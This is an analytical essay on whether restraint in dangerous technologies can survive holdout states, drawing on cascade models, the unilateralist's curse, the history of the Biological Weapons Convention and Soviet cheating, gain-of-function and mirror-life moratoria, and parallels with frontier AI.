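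Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for rioting, meaning the number of others who must riot before they join, ran from 0 to 99. All of them riot, but if someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, one person breaks a window and no one joins in. Granovetter suggests that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. Similarly, in the history of arms control, the collapse of restraint is weak evidence that most states wanted the technology, and its survival is weak evidence that most had firmly given it up.

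Counting defectors leaves out which states they are. A government may ignore five distant defectors but react at once to a neighbour, as people expected when they forecast that nuclear weapons would spread from rival to rival. No one can know a state's threshold in advance, and its own government may not know it until it has to decide.

### Paying the right state

In *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2011), the economists Heal and Kunreuther give payoffs that produce the chain in the table's first row. Ten states, numbered 1 to 10, can each join a treaty or stay out. A state that stays out gets 0.91 times its own number, so state 1 gets 0.91 and state 10 gets 9.1. A state that joins gets 1 for every other member.

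If all ten states are members of the treaty, each gets 9. If state 10 leaves, the remaining members get 8 each. State 9 can get 8.19 outside the treaty, so it leaves too. The others then get 7 each, but state 8 can get 7.28 outside, so it also leaves, and the rest follow one at a time.

Heal and Kunreuther treat full membership as an equilibrium, but with their numbers it narrowly fails to be one. State 10 gets 9 inside the treaty and 9.1 outside, so it is an unconditional holdout that will always leave unless someone pays it slightly more than 0.1 to stay. If it left, the other nine would lose about 40 in total. If no payment would keep state 10 in, the members can stop the collapse at one defector by paying state 9 a little over 0.19 to stay.

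If all ten states agreed to deplore defection but their payoffs stayed the same, the agreement would achieve less than either payment. Heal and Kunreuther use the term "tipping set" for a group whose change of strategy leads everyone else to change too. If that group is small, agreement among its members is enough. Money can change a state's threshold, but in an arms race a security guarantee may do more, because a state with a powerful protector loses less if it holds back while a rival advances. It makes sense to offer these incentives to a state that is close to defecting and whose defection would set off others, even if it is not the largest or most dangerous.

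Payments reward reluctance, so a state that would have stayed anyway has a reason to threaten to leave. The scheme also requires one state's restraint to make restraint more attractive to the next, and it is doubtful how often that happens. It happened with unleaded petrol, where the United States switched first and bore the cost of finding a substitute for lead and adapting engines to it. Japanese and European carmakers had to build such engines for the American market anyway, so other countries had little left to pay for except changes to their refineries. The European Union also went first on greenhouse gases and urged others to follow, but Heal and Kunreuther concede that its lead alone was not enough to make them do so.

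A military technology may work the other way, because it may be worth more to the next state when fewer states have it. Restraint by a leader still helps if followers have been relying on its discoveries, as Joy thought they did with biological weapons, because they then have to spend more on their own programmes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines AI agreements enforced through devices in the chips, judges an agreement's stability by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning the race, since a smaller gain gives everyone less reason to defect first.

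### Weakest links and best efforts

Barrett's book sorts goods that benefit all countries according to whose effort determines the result. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest link, because the disease survives if one country fails to eliminate it. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, and Anomaly says that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make a difference. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, since one capable country can do it for everyone.

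The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces a table in which Barrett puts nuclear non-proliferation and bans on nuclear testing and biotechnology research in a separate class, "mutual restraint", which countries supply by not doing something. Barrett marks enforcement in this class as difficult and cost sharing as unnecessary. The second judgement is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above, in which a small payment to one state saves the agreement. Although states don't have to pay to build anything, some can lose far more from restraint than others.

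If a single accident or attack could kill people everywhere, restraint is a weakest-link good, and a small country with one careless laboratory matters as much as a superpower. If each additional programme adds some risk, restraint is closer to a sum of efforts, and partial restraint is worth having. A cascade can make the second case resemble the first, because one state's refusal leads all the others to abandon restraint.

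Defences such as vaccines and detection systems differ from restraint because one successful effort can be enough to protect many countries. A few countries may therefore be able to supply protection even when they cannot get every country to show restraint. AI Impacts puts the technical work of making superintelligence safe in this class and expects that some government would seriously attempt it if there were no race. Even then, such goods tend to be scarce because each capable country would rather another one paid.

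Restraint is easier to organise if everyone knows where the danger begins. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) finds that uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be makes no difference to whether a treaty works, while uncertainty about the emissions level that would trigger it typically makes coordination collapse. A country that knows its next tonne of emissions will bring disaster has a selfish reason not to emit it. If the threshold is unknown, each country can hope that its own emissions will not cross it. Developers of a new technology usually don't know where the threshold is either.

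Anomaly's more basic complaint is that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good too far by applying it to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. Many people may want those technologies or have no opinion about them, and a ban is a good for everyone only if everyone would recognise the result as a benefit. A state that sincerely expects a technology to do more good than harm is not free riding when it refuses to stop.

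### The unilateralist's curse

Such sincere disagreement is enough to produce a holdout, without rivalry or greed. If each of N states has an independent probability p of going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of 20 states independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 64 per cent. To bring that down to 10 per cent, each state's chance of refusing would have to fall to about half of one per cent.

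Bostrom and colleagues show how a harmful initiative can go ahead even when every actor wants what is best for everybody. Each actor estimates the initiative's value, with a random error, and proceeds if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the initiative worthwhile. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is about half with four actors and about 97 per cent with twenty. Whether the initiative goes ahead depends on the most optimistic estimate, even though the average may be excellent. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

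Bostrom and colleagues give the race to build the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit this with starting the British project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, after coming to think he had overestimated the German threat. Other physicists may have made the same discovery and kept quiet, but that could not undo his decision to share it.

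The curse also works in reverse, when one actor can block something that needs everyone's agreement. If a treaty requires twenty ratifications and each country has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the treaty has a 64 per cent chance of failing. Letting the treaty enter into force with fewer members removes that veto but leaves some countries outside it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors who can each proceed with an initiative alone should become less willing to do so. They can share their evidence before deciding. They can also discount their own judgement, because an actor who is the only one wanting to go ahead has probably overestimated the benefits. In one version of the model, with four actors, an actor should proceed only if its estimate of the initiative's value exceeds 1, rather than 0. A third option is to accept a majority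 vote even when they disagree with it. National law is not enough, because the country that views the initiative most favourably will be the most likely to permit it.

The proposal works poorly for a holdout state, which is the race argument's main concern. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries capable of altering the climate, where four agree to abide by a vote and the fifth wants a vote but intends to proceed whatever the result. They suggest that it might be fair to exclude the fifth from voting. Doing so may encourage others to comply, but it does not stop the fifth country's project.

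Dissenters are also sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not, and they admit that much recognised progress began with mavericks. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential, which the curse partly corrected. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends mavericks more firmly. The objection is strong against a general rule of conformity but weaker against a rule for irreversible projects that could kill millions, because others could not later correct a maverick's mistake.

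For states, the 64 per cent figure is an illustration. Governments that read the same evidence will tend to make the same mistakes, and if they all made the same decision, twenty of them would be no more likely than one to produce a holdout. Self-interest, which the model leaves out, could push the figure up.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers what could go wrong if any one of many actors could do enormous harm. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Banning research would not have kept the method secret for long, and nobody could have removed all the glass and metal. Real bombs turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that beforehand.

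The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
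- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

Several of Bostrom's scenarios show how a holdout can matter. The easy bomb would let anyone harm everyone. A weapon that made a nuclear first strike safe for the attacker would tempt even peaceful states to strike before a rival did. Much worse global warming would come from millions of people each doing a little damage for a small private gain. Bostrom adds a case that no agreement would prevent, in which an experiment that all the responsible parties wrongly believe is safe destroys the world.

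He thinks a general halt to technology is hopeless and would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing particularly dangerous lines of work and speeding up protective ones. He sees preventive policing and global governance as the two general protections. Preventive policing would let a state intercept anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction, and global governance would compel states to cooperate. Some dangers would need both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be "unacceptable if even a single state" failed to police its citizens closely enough. He compares a country that refused such policing because its constitution protected privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates.

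To show what this might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom warns that despots could use it to put down rebellion, a majority could use it to impose its beliefs, and people who knew they were always being recorded might stop saying anything unconventional. He also warns that if a bad ideology captured a world government, no other country would be left to show a better way.

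These dangers are hard to weigh against the benefits because the surveillance would have to exist before anyone knew whether it was necessary. Bostrom argues that a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, while building such a system takes years. But the same argument would hold every year without such a discovery, so a government that wanted the powers for other reasons could repeat it indefinitely. Bostrom suggests building the capacity and leaving most of it unused, and admits that even this could make oppression more likely.

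The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to anything like the easy bomb, and stresses the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. If Hanson is right about the trend, the case for the remedies is much weaker, since Bostrom treats its strength as roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

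The remedies also do little to escape the race argument. Policing at home does not restrain the government that does it, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states with strong control over their populations. A world authority could restrain governments, but they would first have to agree to create it, and any of them could hold out. Bostrom observes that holdouts can delay such agreements for decades, and by the time one country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The alternative he mentions is a superpower dominant enough to impose order on everyone else. Other powers would have strong reasons to race to prevent that, or to become the superpower themselves.

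### When the technology gets cheaper

How far a society would have to go down this road depends on how many actors could hold out, and that number is rarely fixed. A new technology may at first need rare equipment and expert staff. Bostrom describes a period of perhaps several years in which only specialists in one type of laboratory could use a dangerous discovery, and in which careful screening of those people would noticeably reduce the risk. As the method becomes easier, the number of capable actors grows. The formula for at least one refusal gives these results:

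| Chance that each actor goes ahead | 5 actors | 20 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |

Diplomats can bargain with each of five capable states, but with a hundred capable laboratories, even a 1 per cent chance of refusal at each makes a holdout more likely than not. The table may also understate this risk. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors lack a capability only because they judged the initiative harmful and stopped preparing for it, so those that remain capable are disproportionately the ones that want to use that capability.

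Lower costs can also restart a cascade. In the ten-state example, restraint survived because no state was willing to defect after seeing only one other do so. If a cheaper programme lowers one state's threshold from 2 back to 1, all ten defect, even though no government has become more hostile and no new state has acquired the technology.

Falling costs sometimes help restraint. Heal and Kunreuther credit European subsidies and Chinese factories with making solar panels much cheaper, which made it less expensive to give up fossil fuels. Governments can also keep some dangerous steps expensive or limit who can take them. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because it could allow a bomb-maker to use a smaller plant. For biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories do not need their own DNA synthesis machines.

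## Biological weapons and dangerous pathogen research

The history of biological weapons is close to a test of the race argument. The United States gave up a whole class of weapons without waiting for other countries. The Soviet Union promised to do the same, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme any country has had.

### Renunciation and cheating

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive programme, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research, such as vaccines. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reprints part of his statement, in which he hoped that "the examples we set today" would help create understanding between nations. His advisers had more practical reasons. The weapons acted slowly and unpredictably, and the United States already had nuclear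 weapons to deter an attack. American research might also teach poorer countries to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Joy later stressed this last reason.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Ward (2004) points out in *The BWC Protocol* that it was the first arms control agreement to ban an entire class of weapons. But it contained no formal means of verification, so members had to police one another with their own intelligence services. A state that found evidence of cheating could call for consultations or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Convention's central ban also depends on intent. A state may keep dangerous microbes only for protective or other peaceful purposes, so the same laboratory can be legal or illegal depending on what its government plans to do.

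The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since the 1920s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, dates the decision to rebuild it around genetic engineering to between 1969 and 1971, so Soviet leaders decided to expand their programme at about the time Nixon decided to end the American one. The new programme had five military facilities. Nearly 50 more institutes and factories worked under civilian cover, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*.

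The Soviet documents remain secret, and the former scientists who have talked were not senior enough to know what the Politburo discussed. Zilinskas infers the motives from what they did learn. The old programme had left behind institutions with an interest in a new one. The General Staff saw uses for the weapons in a nuclear war with the United States or a war with China. Leading biologists, who were not particularly interested in weapons, wanted money for modern genetics and knew that the best way to get it was to "play the military card". They told the leadership that the Soviet Union had to respond to similar American work.

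The United States had no biological weapons programme after 1969, but Soviet leaders had some reason to think it did. In the late 1960s the US government ran a covert disinformation campaign that falsely implied it had a clandestine biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" in their history of the Soviet programme, which FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises. They think the campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, in which case the Soviet Union was partly racing against a programme that had already ended.

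The Soviet Union's expectation that it could keep the programme secret also mattered. Hiding the programme meant giving up deterrence, since a weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. The Soviet Union hoped to gain surprise instead, because an enemy that did not know about the weapons could not prepare a defence against them. The temptation to gain this kind of advantage by cheating in secret makes an arms agreement a prisoner's dilemma.

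Diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to its followers, helped the Soviet Union cheat. Soviet scientists apparently used American weapons documents that the United States declassified in the 1970s. The US government reclassified many of them in 2001, but it could not recall copies that had circulated freely for decades. This supports Joy's view that a leader's weapons research can arm its rivals. It also shows that the benefit of stopping is limited, because a country that gives up a line of research can't take back what it has already found.

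American intelligence saw little of the programme for most of its existence. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a secret facility in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people and aroused suspicion abroad, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Senior scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992 revealed the programme's real size. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had violated the Convention and ordered it to stop. That September, Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its facilities, but it did not keep the promise for its military institutes. Zilinskas says the defence ministry kept them running in secret, and since Vladimir Putin came to power Russia has again claimed that all the Soviet work was defensive. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not rule out that some offensive work continued, or that things were better than outsiders feared.

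### Why the United States did not resume

A supporter of the race argument can fairly point to this record. The Soviet Union continued despite the American example and a treaty it had signed. Premise 2, that someone will continue, was true for at least twenty years, and the rest of the world did not know it.

The United States has never resumed its offensive programme, even after learning that its main rival had cheated on an enormous scale. Other countries did not rush to acquire biological weapons either, although American officials suspected several of having programmes. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that biological weapons "did not become widespread" in the way that many commentators had feared.

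Ignorance partly explains why the United States did not match the Soviet biological weapons programme. In Granovetter's model, people react only to the defections they can see, and for most of the 1970s and 1980s Washington did not know how large the Soviet programme was. It had suspicions, which it made public in the 1980s, but it did not build weapons in response. Still, this was a less severe test of restraint than it looks. The first important defector arrived in 1989 and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, so the United States had only about two years in which it both knew about a large programme and faced the Soviet Union.

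Low military value and nuclear deterrence together explain more. In Gan's formulas, joining a rival's race is worthwhile only if it recovers enough control to outweigh the added cost and danger. A country that could already answer any attack with nuclear weapons would have recovered very little by adding biological weapons. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, and its generals still wanted biological ones. American planners judged biological weapons to have low military value and Soviet planners did not, perhaps because Soviet scientists and institutes pressed the opposite view on them.

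The effect of moral revulsion is harder to measure, but chemical weapons offer a useful comparison because they were also widely abhorred. The United States kept its chemical stockpile throughout the Cold War and resumed production in 1987, largely because of the Soviet arsenal. The American government was therefore willing to match a rival's repugnant weapons when its armed forces thought they would be useful on a battlefield. That counts against a purely moral explanation of restraint on biological weapons, though the comparison is imperfect because a treaty already banned possessing biological weapons but not chemical ones.

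The norm against biological weapons may have shaped cheating more than it prevented it. Soviet leaders hid their programme, and Russia now denies that it existed instead of defending it or leaving the Convention. Such secrecy makes the weapons less useful, because a government cannot threaten anyone with weapons it says it doesn't have.

Of the three explanations, low value to a nuclear power seems the strongest. Ignorance postponed the test, and the norm made it harder to start again. If so, the race argument was right that someone would continue but wrong that this would leave the country that stopped at a serious disadvantage. No one can be quite sure of the second point, since the Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war with the United States. If it had, the surprise its planners hoped for might have worked.

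### The protocol that failed in 2001

After Yeltsin's admission and the discovery that Iraq had also had a programme, the Convention's members tried to add the inspections it lacked. A special conference in 1994 set up negotiations on a legally binding protocol. Under the resulting draft, each country would declare certain facilities, inspectors would visit some of them, and a member could demand an investigation of a suspicious site. These measures were meant to make a government that was considering cheating less confident that it could hide it, though few people expected them to catch every cheat.

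On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no changes could make it acceptable. Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, explained why in a speech to the other delegations, printed in full in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). His main reason was the number of places where a country could do forbidden work. Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that they kept changing. Almost any site that did a fair amount of biological work could switch to weapons work.

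Mahley contrasted this with chemical weapons, for which an inspection system already existed. Their ingredients also have legitimate uses, but for economic reasons only a limited number of plants make them, and those plants are easy to recognise because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. Inspectors can visit all of them regularly, and if they find one that its government did not declare, they have reason to be suspicious. They would not have the same reason to suspect a biological laboratory that was missing from a list, because most laboratories would be missing.

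Under the draft, inspectors would therefore have visited a sample of a sample, mostly in countries with a lot of biotechnology and little reason to cheat. If inspectors made 100 random visits a year among 20,000 sites, one secret laboratory would have a 0.5 per cent chance of a visit in a given year and about a 5 per cent chance over ten years. But a programme with 50 sites, like the Soviet one, would have about a 92 per cent chance of at least one visit in ten years.

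That calculation assumes that the secret sites are in the pool and that any visit to one would expose the programme. Mahley believed that a visit to a guilty site would have "almost no chance" of finding anything useful. If each visit had a 5 per cent chance of exposing the programme, the chance of catching the 50-site programme over ten years would fall from 92 per cent to about 12. So the disagreement was largely about what an inspector could learn inside a building. The Clinton administration had accepted that the Convention could not be fully verified, but supported a protocol because it thought more openness would still deter some violations. The Bush administration saw much the same weaknesses and concluded that the inspections would deter nobody.

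Mahley also argued that the inspections would harm honest countries. Drug companies might lose trade secrets, and rivals could make false accusations that a company could disprove only by revealing more. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme (research to protect people against biological attack), so it had the most to expose. A complete list of biodefence sites would have shown an attacker where American defences were weak, but an incomplete list would have let a cheating country hide weapons work at the sites it left out.

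Many diplomats blamed the American refusal for the collapse, but Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway, because decisions needed consensus and several participants wanted things that would have weakened the Convention. Russia proposed that a facility should count as innocent if it held less than a fixed quantity of a dangerous agent, which would have allowed small stocks regardless of intent. At first it wanted only the Security Council, where it had a veto, to be able to order an investigation. It later proposed to exclude evidence from defectors, who had supplied most of what the world knew about the Soviet programme. Many developing countries were more interested in technical aid and freer trade in biological equipment than in inspections, and Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to dismantle the suppliers' export controls.

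Ward's case is persuasive about Russia, whose proposals fit the interests of a country with something to hide. It is weaker as a prediction, because most delegations seem to have thought the chairman's compromise text was adequate, and countries often abandon their demands on the last night of a negotiation. The United States withdrew first, so nobody found out whether the countries still making demands would have dropped them.

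### The talks in late 2026

For more than twenty years after that, the Convention's members did not negotiate on verification. They returned to it in 2022, when a review conference created a working group with seven topics, including compliance, transparency and help for developing countries. By the end of the group's session in August 2026, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of its final report's text, formally or informally. Richard Guthrie adds in his daily reports for CBW Events that every paragraph remains provisional until members accept the whole document.

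The figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because on verification the draft would only create another working group to develop possible measures, some of which might be legally binding. In August the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding", and delegates spent days on which topics the group could discuss before settling most of the list on the last afternoon. The draft goes further on other matters, and would create one standing body to follow advances in science and another to organise assistance. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on the scientific body and a deep dispute over controls on the transfer of materials and equipment.

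The Convention's almost 190 members decide by consensus, so each has a veto. Most delegations broadly support the draft, and the recent objections have come mainly from Russia and Iran. The United States has also stood alone on some points, such as whether the assistance fund may accept money from donors that are not members.

American policy on verification has become unclear. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal had few specifics, but Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the Convention's supporters to worry less about the details and to use the political opening. American officials held an event in Geneva that December. According to The Trench, they described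 many uses of AI in biology but mentioned verification only briefly and did not explain how AI would do it. At the formal meeting of members the same day, Russia blocked the agenda.

The working group's last session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the Convention had helped to prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years but still had no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Members will take the result to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". A few delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better. In personal reflections for CBW Events, Guthrie suggests the Geneva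 Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons.

### Pausing risky research

Most dangerous biology is done outside weapons programmes. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and it is controversial when it may make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters say the research helps them recognise natural threats and prepare vaccines, while critics answer that an accident could start the kind of pandemic it was supposed to prevent.

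In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked scientists with other sources of money to stop voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals. The United States had acted unilaterally, and no other government is known to have followed its example or to have expanded its own research to take advantage of the pause.

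President Trump went further in an executive order of 5 May 2025, which ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other "countries of concern", and in any country without adequate oversight. The order also suspended federally funded research of this kind in the United States until officials had written a new policy, due within 120 days. It called for a strategy to cover research that receives no federal money. The deadline for the new policy passed in September 2025 without one.

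The order fits poorly with what the same administration says about AI. In his speech to the United Nations, Trump blamed the Covid-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", a disputed claim, and said that many countries were continuing extremely risky research. He therefore accepted premise 2 for pathogens as firmly as Bessent accepts it for AI. But nobody in the administration concluded that America had to continue gain-of-function work because China would.

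The difference lies in premise 3. If a Chinese laboratory enhances a virus, Americans are at risk from an accident there, and an American laboratory doing the same would add to that risk. Scientists do compete for prestigious publications and patents, but getting there first gives their country no power to impose its will on others. In Gan's formulas, the strategic prize is close to zero, so a rival's refusal to stop gives a state hardly any reason to continue. A single holdout can still cause a catastrophe, so restraint remains a weakest-link good in that respect, but there is little to set off a cascade.

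Kurzweil's worry about driving work underground is more relevant here than the race argument. When the United States pays for research in another country, it can attach safety rules to the money and ask to see the results. If it withdraws, the work may stop, or it may continue with local money and less supervision. The executive order is based on the assumption that stopping some work will outweigh losing supervision of the rest. That is plausible for expensive projects that depend on American grants, but much less so for research in China, which can easily pay for its own.

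### When defence looks like attack

Risky research can spread from country to country through defensive work. A government that suspects a rival of developing a new biological weapon will want to know what the weapon could do, so that it can prepare vaccines and detectors. To find out, it may have to create something similar. The rival then sees a secret laboratory working with dangerous organisms and has its own reasons to investigate.

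The United States moved in this direction in the late 1990s, when the Central Intelligence Agency built a copy of a Soviet biological bomb and tested it without any live agent. The New York Times revealed the project in September 2001, a few weeks after the government had rejected the protocol, partly to protect its biodefence secrets. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal, but even if they were right, a Russian analyst who saw only the bomb would have found that hard to believe.

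Jervis's problem of the missile submarines also applies here, and the Convention makes it harder because it depends on intent, which photographs cannot show. Russia still presses the working group to consider a proposal for countries to report their overseas military laboratories, which suggests how easily one government's disease research can look like a weapons programme to another.

Openness would weaken the spiral, since a state has less need to hide a defensive programme than an offensive one. But, as Mahley argued, governments have honest reasons to keep some of their defences secret. The danger from defensive research is real but limited, because it gives a state a reason to study the weapons its rival might have, but not to produce them in quantity or train soldiers to use them.

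### Companies that sell DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies that make it. Careful companies screen their orders by checking both the customer and the requested sequence for signs of danger. In 2009 a group of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has voluntary membership, to set common standards. Its members are usually said to hold about 80 per cent of the world market.

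The protection that 80 per cent screening coverage gives depends on who is ordering. If a dangerous customer picked a supplier at random, four out of five such orders would be screened, but a customer who knows which companies do not screen would go to one of them. Partial screening therefore works best against people who are careless, badly informed or in a hurry. It also leaves the authorities with fewer suppliers to worry about.

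Here the race argument applies to companies almost unchanged. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that does it may lose business to one that doesn't. Governments fund so much research that they can remove much of that disadvantage without anyone's agreement. In 2024 the US government told scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. A foreign company that wanted those customers would have had to meet the American standard, much as foreign carmakers had to build engines for unleaded petrol. Trump's order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to replace the rules with ones that were easier to enforce, and they missed that deadline too. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require suppliers in the European Union to screen.

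Such rules affect only suppliers that want American or European customers. Laboratories with their own synthesis machines may not need a supplier at all, which is why Bostrom would prefer to keep synthesis in a few closely monitored companies. Still, this is an unusual case in which a large buyer acting alone makes restraint more profitable for others.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses only one form of each of the most important ones. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 specialists thought it would take at least a decade. In December of that year, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to create mirror life themselves, warned in the journal Science that nobody should try. They feared that the immune systems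 of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that natural predators might not keep them in check, so an escape could be lethal and irreversible.

They recommended that scientists not create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed it was safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt. In 2025 the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester held meetings on the subject, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. When the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock in January 2026, it listed mirror life among the threats to humanity and noted that governments had no common plan for it. None of these recommendations binds a state. The Convention has no permanent scientific body that could take up the question, though the working group's draft includes one that might.

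If restraint can work anywhere in biology, it ought to work for mirror life. The feared harm from a mirror organism would fall on everyone, including the country that caused it, so it would be a poor weapon for a state that wanted to survive its use. Countries would also give up little by abstaining, because chemists can already make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, without making anything that lives. Nobody yet has a programme to defend, unlike the Soviet biologists, whose institutes, careers and budgets depended on continuing their work.

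Deciding where to stop research is hard. A complete living mirror cell is an obvious line, but by the time anyone is close to making one, most of the necessary knowledge may already be public and many laboratories may be able to take the last step. An earlier line would give more protection but would block some useful chemistry, and scientists who work on mirror molecules have objected to it. The line also needs to be clear, because Barrett's work on climate treaties found that countries coordinate best when everyone knows where the danger begins. The unilateralist's curse matters more here than rivalry, because one confident group that thinks the warning is exaggerated could do the damage without trying to beat anyone.

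### How far AI resembles biology

AI shares several features with these cases. It is dual-use, so no inspector can classify a project by its tools alone. Knowledge spreads from leaders to followers through publication, imitation and theft. A serious accident could hurt countries that took no part in the work. Defensive research can also require creating the thing people fear, as when a laboratory studies how to protect computer networks by building an AI system that can attack them.

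But AI offers governments far more than biological weapons did. Nixon gave up weapons that earned no money and that his generals could do without. A government that stopped frontier AI would be asking companies to abandon products they already sell, and its armed forces to do without a technology they expect to use for intelligence, planning and weapons. Restraint over biological weapons survived the discovery that a state had cheated, largely because cheating brought so little advantage. Nobody can assume that cheating on an AI treaty would bring so little, and anyone who believes that superintelligence would be decisive has to assume the opposite. Some people cite the Convention as a model for an AI treaty, but such a treaty would lack the condition that probably did most to make the Convention succeed.

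Rivals can also see each other's AI progress. The Soviet biological weapons programme could not frighten other countries into an arms race while they did not know about it. AI companies announce their new models and publish their benchmark scores, so other countries can see within days that one has refused to slow down. If each state abandons restraint once enough others have, as people in Granovetter's model join a riot once enough others have, public progress will lead states to defect sooner than a hidden programme would.

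Training the most capable models takes very large data centres, which are easier for inspectors to spot because they are full of specialised chips and use as much electricity as a city. On Mahley's scale they are much closer to chemical plants than to biology laboratories, because they are few and recognisable, and an undeclared one would itself be suspicious. Inspectors would still have to find out what the computers inside were doing, which is a version of the problem that caused the protocol to fail. Someone who copies a finished model can also run it on far less equipment than its makers needed to train it.

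Biology also has far more capable actors than AI. Thousands of laboratories can do sophisticated biology, and one might be enough to start a pandemic. Only a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, can build a frontier AI system. The US and Chinese governments could therefore stop most frontier AI work if they both wanted to, but no two governments could do the same for pathogen research. This advantage would shrink as training became cheaper. AI could then have many potential holdouts, as biology does, while still offering a prize that biology never did.

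## Nuclear weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of restraint than biological ones, because nearly every government believes that they work. They can deter an invasion, and a state without them may have to give way to a neighbour that has them. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Ozone-depleting chemicals were worth much less to the countries that made them, and a treaty has almost ended their production. A few states refused to join the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and some companies cheated on the ozone treaty, but neither treaty collapsed.

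### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the terms to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium, and would license and inspect the rest.

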